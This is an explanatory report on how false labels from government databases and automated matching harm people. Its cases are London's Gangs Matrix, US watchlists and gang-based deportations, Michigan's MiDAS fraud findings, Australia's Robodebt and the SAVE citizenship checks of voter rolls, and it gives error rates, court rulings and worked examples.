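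London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the riots of 2011. The Matrix scored each person's risk of violence and listed about 3,800 people in 2017. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, examined how the force and its local branches ran the list but did not test a sample of entries, so the 2018 enforcement notice gives no error rate. The Commissioner found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, that some branches kept informal lists of people who had been removed, and that police shared data too widely. The mayor's office also reviewed the Matrix that year and found that 38% of those listed posed little or no risk of committing violence.

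The force removed many low-risk people from the Matrix and, in 2022, conceded in a lawsuit that it had operated the database unlawfully. It closed the Matrix in 2024 and introduced another system for assessing violent offenders. In all three places, evidence of faults reduced what police could do with a particular database, but only after years of audits and lawsuits. It did not remove labels that other agencies had already copied.

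### Why a lead need not be proof

The agencies reply that critics judge these lists by the wrong standard. They argue that investigators have to begin with incomplete information and would have nothing left to investigate if they needed proof before looking more closely at anyone. According to Latin Times, the FBI described its watchlisting system as a "tripwire". A police officer who gets an alert is supposed to call the screening centre to confirm the person's identity, and a watchlist entry alone does not justify an arrest.

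The agencies' other argument is that missing an attacker costs far more than delaying a traveller. Suppose *M* is the cost of missing an attacker and *F* the cost of wrongly stopping someone. If the chance that a person is an attacker is *p*, stopping that person is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed attack does 100,000 times as much harm as a short search, officials should search anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker. This policy can be right even though almost everyone they search will be innocent.

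The agencies fear missing an attacker, as they did before the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit on 25 December 2009. The bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, was not on the watchlist, although his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him and the government had a file on him. State Department staff had also misspelled his name at first, so they did not notice that he held a valid US visa.

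Both arguments work for a brief search after an official has confirmed the person's identity, but they become weaker as the consequences grow. If the person faces years in prison, and that harm is 10,000 times greater than the harm of a short search, the required probability under the same formula rises from 0.001% to about 9%. The formula also assumes that extra searches do not interfere with one another. Officials at the screening centre told GAO that their call centre would be overloaded if local police reported every possible match, so too many weak leads can make it harder to act on a good one.

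Even the check meant to ensure that police treat an alert only as a lead is unreliable. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with state and local police bodies, officials said their officers did not always call the centre when they should. In 13, they said not all officers were ready to handle an encounter. GAO warned that such officers might improperly arrest someone or overlook a real suspect. The No Fly List raises a more basic objection, because its entries are not just leads. The government can use it to ban people from flying indefinitely without charging them with a crime, which already penalizes someone who lives across an ocean from their family.

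### Gang labels as grounds for deportation

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, against Venezuelans whom officials identified as members of the gang Tren de Aragua. On 15 March the government flew 238 Venezuelans to El Salvador, 137 of them under the act, and paid the country to hold them in a high-security prison. Most had no chance to contest the gang label before they left.

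Immigration officers used a points system to identify gang members, and eight points were generally enough to classify someone as a confirmed member. Officers could give four points for tattoos they associated with the gang and another four for its insignia or style of dress, although their guide said to consult a supervisor and lawyers if all the points came from symbols or associations. Border Patrol had warned in an earlier document that clock and rose tattoos and Chicago Bulls clothing were common among Venezuelans and did not reliably indicate membership. If that was correct, officers could misidentify men as members even when they recorded every tattoo accurately.

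The government said that its assessments relied on much more than tattoos. But an immigration official, Robert Cerna, acknowledged in court that many of the men had no criminal record in the United States. He argued that the lack of specific information about them "actually highlights the risk they pose". On that reasoning, a lack of evidence counted towards membership, just as evidence against a man did. ProPublica and other news organisations reported that, according to government data, only 32 of the 238 had US convictions, six of them for violent crimes. These figures show that many of the labels had little independent evidence behind them, but they do not measure how many were wrong, because a person can belong to a gang without a conviction.

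Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, was on one of the flights that day. In 2019 local police had recorded him as a member of the gang MS-13, citing his Chicago Bulls hat, his hooded sweatshirt and an unnamed informant. An immigration judge accepted this as a reason to deny him bail, but another judge later barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador because of the danger he faced there. The government admitted that sending him there was an "administrative error", but still defended it by calling him a gang member. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to facilitate his release from Salvadoran custody, and the government brought him back in June to face charges of smuggling migrants, which he denied.

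All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *Trump v. J.G.G.* (April 2025) that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal in court, though they divided over where the plaintiffs should have sued. In May the Supreme Court held that about 24 hours' notice, without information on how to object, was not enough. An appeals court panel ruled in September that Trump had invoked the act unlawfully, but the full appeals court set that decision aside when it agreed to rehear the case.

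These rulings returned some of the burden of proof to the government, but they came too late for the men already in El Salvador, who stayed in prison until a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela in July 2025. In December Judge James Boasberg ruled that the government had denied the 137 men due process, and in February 2026 he ordered it to help some of them return to contest their removal.

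## Automated fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia

When American welfare agencies matched files in the 1980s, staff were supposed to check the hits, and in 1988 Congress required this for matches that used federal records. Two later systems largely omitted the check. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to declare tens of thousands of unemployment claims fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Both systems treated a mismatch between two records as a debt unless the person could explain it.

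### How MiDAS decided that someone had lied

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. A case usually began when the program detected a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and what the claimant declared. An examiner could also open one, for instance after an employer objected that the person had quit. The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen to deal with the agency online, and 14 if they used the post. If no answer arrived in time, the program found by default that the person had committed fraud.

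People who answered the form could still be found to have committed fraud. The form was multiple choice, and certain options led to that finding even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud means deceiving the agency on purpose, but the program had no way to assess intent. It followed *logic trees*, fixed sequences of if-then rules that the agency had written. The form also did not give the facts behind the suspicion or warn that the agency would treat a failure to respond as guilt.

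The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. It demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the lawsuit. If people did not appeal within 30 days, the program added interest and arranged to seize their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

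Not replying was weak evidence of fraud, because many of the people the agency wrote to had stopped claiming benefits long before. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, MiDAS searched six years of earlier claims, some dating from 2007. Cahoo had deleted the agency's emails because she no longer needed benefits. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved, and the questionnaire went to her old address. The agency took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided her case, but the log showed that the computer had moved it from one stage to the next within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

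Mendyk's case also shows why intent mattered. She accepted that she had reported her earnings wrongly, but said it was a mistake. She later signed a court settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,794. The agency had originally demanded $9,355 in benefits plus $22,702 in penalties.

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, suggested that the software only recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review. But CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". The agency let the computer decide in most cases.

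### What Michigan's review found

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the first part of the state's review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent. By the end of 2016 the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that 2,571 people were due refunds totalling $5.4 million.

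The agency finished a larger review in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in which nobody had appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the results:

| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after MiDAS opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

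Investigators made far fewer mistakes than the program did alone, but the agency still reversed almost half of their findings. One likely reason is that staff could use the same logic trees as the software. An investigator who has to treat an unanswered letter as fraud will repeat the computer's mistake. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the others, so the table does not show exactly how many errors staff prevented.

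A person could still owe money after a reversal. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's May 2017 progress report on cases with staff involvement, reported no overpayment in 5% of reversals. In many of the others, people may have received too much through an honest mistake, but they had still faced an accusation of fraud and a penalty larger than the overpayment. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of these reversals, partly because it had often not collected any of the penalty. Over the whole review, it had to refund about $20.8 million.

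### Bauserman and the right to damages

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but kept collecting the debts. In 2017, it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the old findings. Michigan then banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

Getting compensation took longer. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910 in benefits, penalties and interest. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September 2015, three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. The state argued that he could not also claim damages, because unemployment law already provided other remedies.

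In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. It held that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy exists. At that stage the court had to assume that Bauserman's allegations were true, so its ruling did not establish that the agency had violated anyone's rights. The state settled the case later that year for $20 million. Karl Williams, who had joined the lawsuit, did not benefit because the court had dismissed his claim in 2019 for missing a six-month deadline.

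### Income averaging

Australia had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, examined how Robodebt changed this process. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible.

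The tax office's figures covered a whole year, or whatever period the employer had stated, but the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The department therefore divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. The result is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can be badly wrong for a student, a casual worker or anyone out of work for part of the year.

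Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and draws benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each:

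| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due under averaging | not claiming | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. With the 10% penalty it could add, she would have to pay A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay while she was working, but this does not help her, because she was not claiming anything then.

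In this example, the tax office has her annual income right, and she reported each fortnight correctly. The error comes from using the annual figure for a decision it cannot support. Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped to end the scheme, had divided her year between work and benefits in much the same way. Peter Whiteford, a researcher who wrote a report for the royal commission, explains this in his article for The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

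Michigan had a milder version of the same practice. CSG advised the agency to spread earnings over a period if the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures.

### Payslips from five years earlier

The department asked recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy, and averaged their income if they did not. It asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits.

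Many people never saw the letter, because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others logged in and confirmed that their annual income was correct, without being warned that the department would average it. The department had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount, so recipients could not easily find the mistake.

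By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Some first learned of the debt from a debt collector. The department could also reduce debtors' current benefits or take their tax refunds. News reports linked the scheme to suicides, beginning with that of a young man whose death was reported around the end of 2016.

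Nobody knows how many people actually owed money. Recipients with irregular pay can easily report the wrong amount for a fortnight, so some of the debts were probably for real overpayments. The department could not tell which ones from an averaged figure, and it no longer had to find out.

### Five years of legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services identified its central problem, advising that averaging might not comply with a law based on fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers the plan would require new legislation. The proposal sent to the cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

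Complaints filled the Australian press around the end of 2016, after the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought that the department could use averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received this opinion, and the 2014 one after he asked for it. Officials told him, untruthfully, that the human services department had since changed the process to meet the earlier concerns. In his April 2017 report, he did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

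Some recipients took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Several of its members cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and continued to average everyone else's income. Decisions at this level were not public, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

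In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never asked for a final version. When a recipient, Masterton, sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the human services department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The government changed its position only after similar advice from the Solicitor-General that September, and then Amato's lawsuit. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. It settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

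### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim in a class action. The government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel the unpaid debts. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, so the government had collected about 43% of that amount before agreeing to the refunds.

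The class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. In 2023, the royal commission's findings revealed what officials had known, which gave the claimants grounds to reopen the matter. A federal judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each.

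In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to stop this compensation from counting as income, because counting it could have reduced people's benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government expected to make the payments before the end of the year. By then, some of the disputed fortnights would be more than 15 years in the past.

### What officials said, and who was held responsible

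Australian ministers defended Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it, and insisted that the system had not changed. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found little evidence of fraud in the welfare system and described how far officials had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed 57 recommendations, including a body to audit automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them and a six-year limit on recovering debts.

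Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). They included Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister in 2015 and apologised for it as prime minister in 2020. The NACC at first declined to investigate, but began an inquiry in 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Both had already retired, and the NACC did not refer either to prosecutors because some of the main evidence, including admissions to its investigators, was inadmissible in a criminal trial.

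The NACC cleared the other four. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argued that the evidence also confirmed his account that averaging was a longstanding practice. Officials had used it before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average was accurate.

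In Michigan, the agency said it wanted people to get the benefits they were entitled to, but had to stay vigilant against fraud. The companies that helped build MiDAS responded to the lawsuit by saying that the agency had controlled the logic trees. The federal judge allowed the case against them to continue because they had worked closely with the agency on the system. In a later ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the notices did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud. It also refused to grant immunity to two of the agency's managers, who appealed.

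### Why the cost of error did not stop it sooner

Both systems ended, which could support the view that costly errors correct themselves. Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News, while the package it belonged to was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Most of that cost came from refunds and compensation after the scheme had ended. While it was running, a wrong notice cost little to send and often brought in money. Even so, the department had to hire many temporary staff early on to answer questions because its website worked so badly, and it became clear that the savings would fall short. But the government had announced the savings in its budget, and if it had ended the scheme, ministers would have had to admit that they could not deliver them. The government extended the scheme to three more years of income in its 2016–17 budget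 update.

Appeals also put little pressure on agencies, because an agency could correct the cases it lost and keep the money from people who never complained. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit which found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. A private company that lost 92% of its disputes might have doubted its other decisions, but Michigan did not review its remaining fraud findings until the federal government and the courts became involved.

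Both governments took much longer to correct their errors than they gave people to respond. Michigan gave claimants 10 or 14 days to answer a questionnaire, but ran the automatic decisions for 22 months and took another two years to finish reviewing them. Australia stopped averaging income almost three years after the public outcry and five years after the first legal warning. Neither government gave up computer matching. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS could still process some kinds of fraud cases on claims from the pandemic.

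## Citizenship checks in the United States, from 1986 to 2026

The Michigan and Australian systems treated a mismatch between two records as a debt. In Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which the US immigration service has run since the mid-1980s, a missing or outdated record can make a legal immigrant appear to lack legal status, or a citizen appear to be a foreigner. Welfare offices first used SAVE to check immigrants who applied for benefits, and since 2025 states have used it to check the citizenship of tens of millions of voters.

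### Missing records in the 1980s

The immigration service intended SAVE to list every immigrant living legally in the country, so that a welfare office could look up an applicant's status. But in 1985 an official conceded in court that staff had not entered 6.2 million records, according to the Los Angeles Times. The service was creating another 1.4 million records a year, and the backlog was growing. An office that searched for someone whose record was in the backlog would find nothing, just as it would for someone who was in the country illegally.

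Courts in Florida and Illinois found that agencies had refused benefits to hundreds of immigrants who qualified for them. Jacques Augustin, a Haitian farm worker, applied for emergency unemployment pay after a frost stopped Florida's citrus harvest in 1985. Immigration officials relied on faulty computer data and decided that he and hundreds of other Haitian workers were in the country illegally. The workers lost both the benefit and their work permits.

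Colorado tried SAVE for a year and found 17 illegal immigrants. State officials said the programme cost more than it saved by preventing fraud. The count could be low because few illegal immigrants were applying or because the system missed them.

The programme continued despite the wrongful refusals and the poor return in Colorado. The voting-rights group Campaign Legal Center writes in *What Is the SAVE System?* that the programme was launched in 1987 as a tool for agencies across the country. For decades it covered only people who had dealt with the immigration authorities, and before 2025 fewer than a dozen states had agreements to check voters with it. Election officials had to pay for each search and supply the voter's immigration number, which registration forms do not ask for.

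Some states searched for noncitizen voters with their own data instead. Florida drew up a list of about 180,000 possible noncitizens in 2012, then cut it to about 2,600, then 198 and finally 85. The first list included a Second World War veteran born in Brooklyn, according to PolitiFact. Texas abandoned a similar search in 2019 because its method had flagged thousands of citizens.

### Social Security data and bulk searches

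In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states free access to federal citizenship data. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS branch that runs SAVE, worked with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to link the system to Social Security records, which cover most Americans. Election offices could now upload a whole voter roll and check it using full or partial Social Security numbers. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that a USCIS official later said his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks.

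Fair Elections Center (2025), a voting-rights group, notes that DHS did not publish a notice describing the new exchange of Social Security numbers until 31 October. By then Texas had uploaded its voter roll and announced the results.

SAVE first checks the citizenship entry in a person's Social Security record. If the entry lists the person as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases for newer information. Some of the most accurate information is in DHS's own files, but in late 2025 SAVE could not search them without the person's immigration number, which it could not always find.

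ProPublica found the first results, covering searches up to late August 2025, in a document released to the American Civil Liberties Union. SAVE identified 96.3% of voters as citizens, 0.5% as dead and 0.04% as noncitizens. It could not find the other 3.1% or needed more information about them. At that rate, about a million of the 33 million voters whom states had checked by the autumn would be unresolved cases. Under the agreements between DHS and the states that ProPublica reviewed, election officials were to investigate anyone not confirmed as a citizen and, if that failed, ask the voter for proof. Counts of people flagged as noncitizens therefore leave out a much larger group who might have to produce documents.

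### Why SAVE flags citizens

Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they *naturalise*, or become citizens. The Social Security Administration correctly records them as noncitizens at that point but may never update the entry. SAVE then reports a citizen as a possible noncitizen unless it finds newer evidence elsewhere.

Zuzana Kocsisova, who was born in Slovakia and lives in St. Louis, became a citizen in 2019, but SAVE still flagged her. She keeps her naturalisation certificate with a congratulatory letter from Trump. In Boone County, Missouri, the clerk, Brianna Lennon, opened the registration form of the second person on her list and found the initials of one of her employees, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony.

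The Washington Times (2026) describes two other groups at risk. Some people have been citizens since birth but were born abroad and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came as children with permanent residence and automatically became citizens through a parent, but government files still listed them as permanent residents. Linkage errors are also possible, particularly when a state supplies only part of a Social Security number and two voters share a common name.

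### Texas, Missouri and Utah

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them because, a spokeswoman said, it is not an investigative agency. Some counties investigated, while others just wrote to ask voters for proof of citizenship. If a voter did not answer within 30 days, the county could cancel the registration. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) quotes an eligible voter named Nel, who received a notice after voting for almost ten years.

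Estimates of SAVE's error rate depend heavily on assumptions about people who do not reply. In Denton County, SAVE flagged 84 voters, and the county established the status of 26. Twelve proved that they were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The share of flags that were wrong was therefore between 14%, if the remaining 58 voters were all noncitizens, and 83%, if they were all citizens. The county removed everyone who did not reply by the deadline, although its elections administrator suspected that many of them were citizens.

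Texas already held much of the missing evidence. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the citizenship documents people show. The secretary of state's office could have asked the department to check the list before the first letter went out, but asked only in May 2026. The department finished in six weeks, though including the delay the check had taken eight months. The state then told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship those records confirmed, according to Votebeat and The Texas Tribune.

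By September, Texas had confirmed that nearly 600 of the flagged voters, about 22%, were citizens, and had referred 117 others for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) lowered its count of possible noncitizens in Texas from 2,724 to 117. But those 117 were suspected of voting, so they would not include noncitizens who had registered but never voted. The lower count therefore does not mean that the other 2,607 flags were all wrong.

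Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters in SAVE, all of whom it already had some reason to doubt. SAVE flagged more than 1,200 in seven of the state's larger counties. In November 2025 the state told local officials to block flagged voters from voting while it verified the results. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and did not change its voters' status. About 70 county clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state House that the lists contained neighbours, colleagues and people they had registered themselves.

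In January the state sent corrected lists. St. Louis County's fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. USCIS explained that DHS had since gained access to passport data, which contains newer citizenship information on some people born abroad.

At least four-fifths of the flags in St. Louis County were therefore wrong, a far higher share than Texas has confirmed. One reason may be the way Missouri chose whom to search. Narrowing a search usually raises precision, but not if it leaves a higher share of people the system tends to get wrong. If Missouri doubted people's citizenship because of old records of foreign nationality, many of the 6,000 would have been naturalised citizens. Another reason may be that Missouri's first results came before SAVE had the passport data.

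Utah checked several sources before it wrote to anyone. FactCheck.org describes the process in *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*:

| Stage of the review | Voters |
|---|---|
| On the state's roll | about 2 million |
| Citizenship unclear from driving-licence records | 71,314 |
| Still unconfirmed after a SAVE search | 8,836 |
| Still unconfirmed after staff looked at their records | 486 |
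| Confirmed as noncitizens by January 2026 | 1 |

SAVE was useful here because it resolved 88% of the uncertain cases, so staff didn't have to examine them by hand. But staff cleared 94% of the 8,836 people it left unresolved, so a state that treated that whole group as noncitizens would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

The roll probably included more than one noncitizen. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that only 52 of the 486 people answered the state's letter, and that a second audit in April 2026 found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. Even if all 25 were noncitizens, the total would be about one voter in 40,000.

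### How many citizens the system flagged

In September 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the expanded SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. The government had not published an error rate.

The best estimate so far appeared in December, when News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported that an examination of the program had found 22% of flagged people to be citizens. The figure appears to come from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that released a report on SAVE at the same time. In October, Friedman and Orey of the center had described its research as a study of how SAVE performs in practice, based on evidence from election offices.

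Local offices are a good source because they can see the registration form or naturalisation certificate that settles a case. But they cannot settle every case, and their experience may not represent all 26 states. If the study counted unresolved cases as correct flags, the true share of wrong flags is higher than 22%. The 22% figure matches the share that Texas has confirmed, but this is weak support if the study included the Texas cases.

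Suppose that 22% of the flags were wrong everywhere. SAVE would then have flagged 28,635 × 0.22, or about 6,300, citizens. The results of Texas counties' early checks, in which just over 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens, and of St. Louis County's corrections give an idea of how much the answer depends on this assumption:

| Share of flags that are wrong | Citizens flagged | One voter in every | Noncitizens flagged |
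|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the early Texas checks | 1,400 | 45,000 | 27,200 |
| 22%, the December estimate | 6,300 | 10,300 | 22,300 |
| 81%, as in St. Louis County | 23,200 | 2,800 | 5,400 |

Under the middle assumption, SAVE wrongly flags about one voter in 10,000, but more than a fifth of its flags are false because so few registered voters are noncitizens.

Naturalised citizens also face a higher risk than the average of one in 10,000, because most of the errors come from outdated records, which citizens born in the United States rarely have. If naturalised citizens were a tenth of the voters checked and received all the wrong flags, about one in 1,000 of them would have been wrongly flagged.

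### The government's case

Federal officials say that SAVE does not decide who may vote. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs it, acknowledged that SAVE cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad, but said that the states must decide what to do with an unconfirmed result. USCIS sent its results to the states, and Texas sent them on to its counties without checking them. Some counties then passed them straight to the voters, who had to prove their citizenship.

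Supporters can reasonably reply that voter rolls contain errors too and some flags are correct. Christina Adkins, the Texas elections director, said most of the SAVE results were consistent with the state's own licence records. In 2026 New Jersey disclosed that a mistake involving its motor vehicle agency had registered 6,600 noncitizens, of whom fewer than 400 voted, according to News From The States. States had no other federal tool for checking citizenship quickly across several databases. By March 2026 SAVE had also identified more than 330,000 dead people on the rolls, over ten times the number of possible noncitizens.

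USCIS told Congress that SAVE was right 98% of the time in 2025, down from 99% in 2024, and it lowered its accuracy target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times explains that these figures apply to manual checks by staff after SAVE fails to confirm someone's citizenship claim. They do not measure how often the automated search is wrong, so they cannot be used to check the 22% estimate. USCIS said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced staff, but it did not explain the lower target.

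The underlying records can improve. In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced corrections to the records behind nearly 15% of the numbers in active use. The agency had updated some 25 million entries with missing citizenship information and had also filled in 17 million dates of death. In a summer statement carried by the Cibola Citizen, it had put the share updated at just over 10%. E-Verify, a related USCIS system that employers use to check new staff, had a high error rate in its early years, but the government now says it wrongly flags fewer than two people in 1,000.

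The announcement is good evidence that an agency can repair data on a national scale when it makes this a priority. It also means millions of entries were still incomplete when states searched their rolls in 2025. Filling in missing information is different from replacing an old entry that wrongly says "noncitizen", so the announcement does not show how much the main cause of false flags has shrunk. Better records would also make SAVE more dependable for immigration enforcement, and the 2025 agreement did not bar DHS from using the Social Security data for that purpose.

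### The lawsuit over SAVE

In 2025 the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the expansion. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version of SAVE. She ruled that by combining and disclosing sensitive data, the government had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. Her ruling did not depend on how often SAVE was wrong. Another federal judge then ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement.

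On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but lets them investigate individual cases. The majority reasoned that the order had blocked these individual checks too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the other two liberals, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting. The Court allowed SAVE to resume for the time being but did not decide whether the expansion was lawful.

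### A quarter of a million alleged noncitizens

DHS had meanwhile begun a separate search. In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that his administration had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states, including nearly 16,000 in Nevada. Officials had arrived at the Nevada figure by comparing names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers in the state's public voter file with immigration records.

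In August, a DHS official told Nevada's election officials on a call that the 16,000 was "the ceiling" and that staff still had to review each voter. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) drew on a recording of the call in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*. The next day, DHS sent Nevada the voter numbers of 185 people it was confident were noncitizens, about 1% of the original total, and said that more than 14,000 others needed further review. DHS refused to give Nevada details of the 185 matches, so the state could not check them and declined to act.

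The department had also reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most were applicants whose registrations the state was already holding back while it checked their citizenship, and only about 150 of the people on the list had ever voted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026).

These errors did little immediate damage to the department. The inflated totals supported the president's claim that noncitizen voting was widespread, and the corrections came weeks later. Meanwhile, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, threatened election officials with fines or prison if they did not respond adequately to the department's findings. Nevada's officials asked about the threat on the call and learned that the department had not referred any of them for prosecution.

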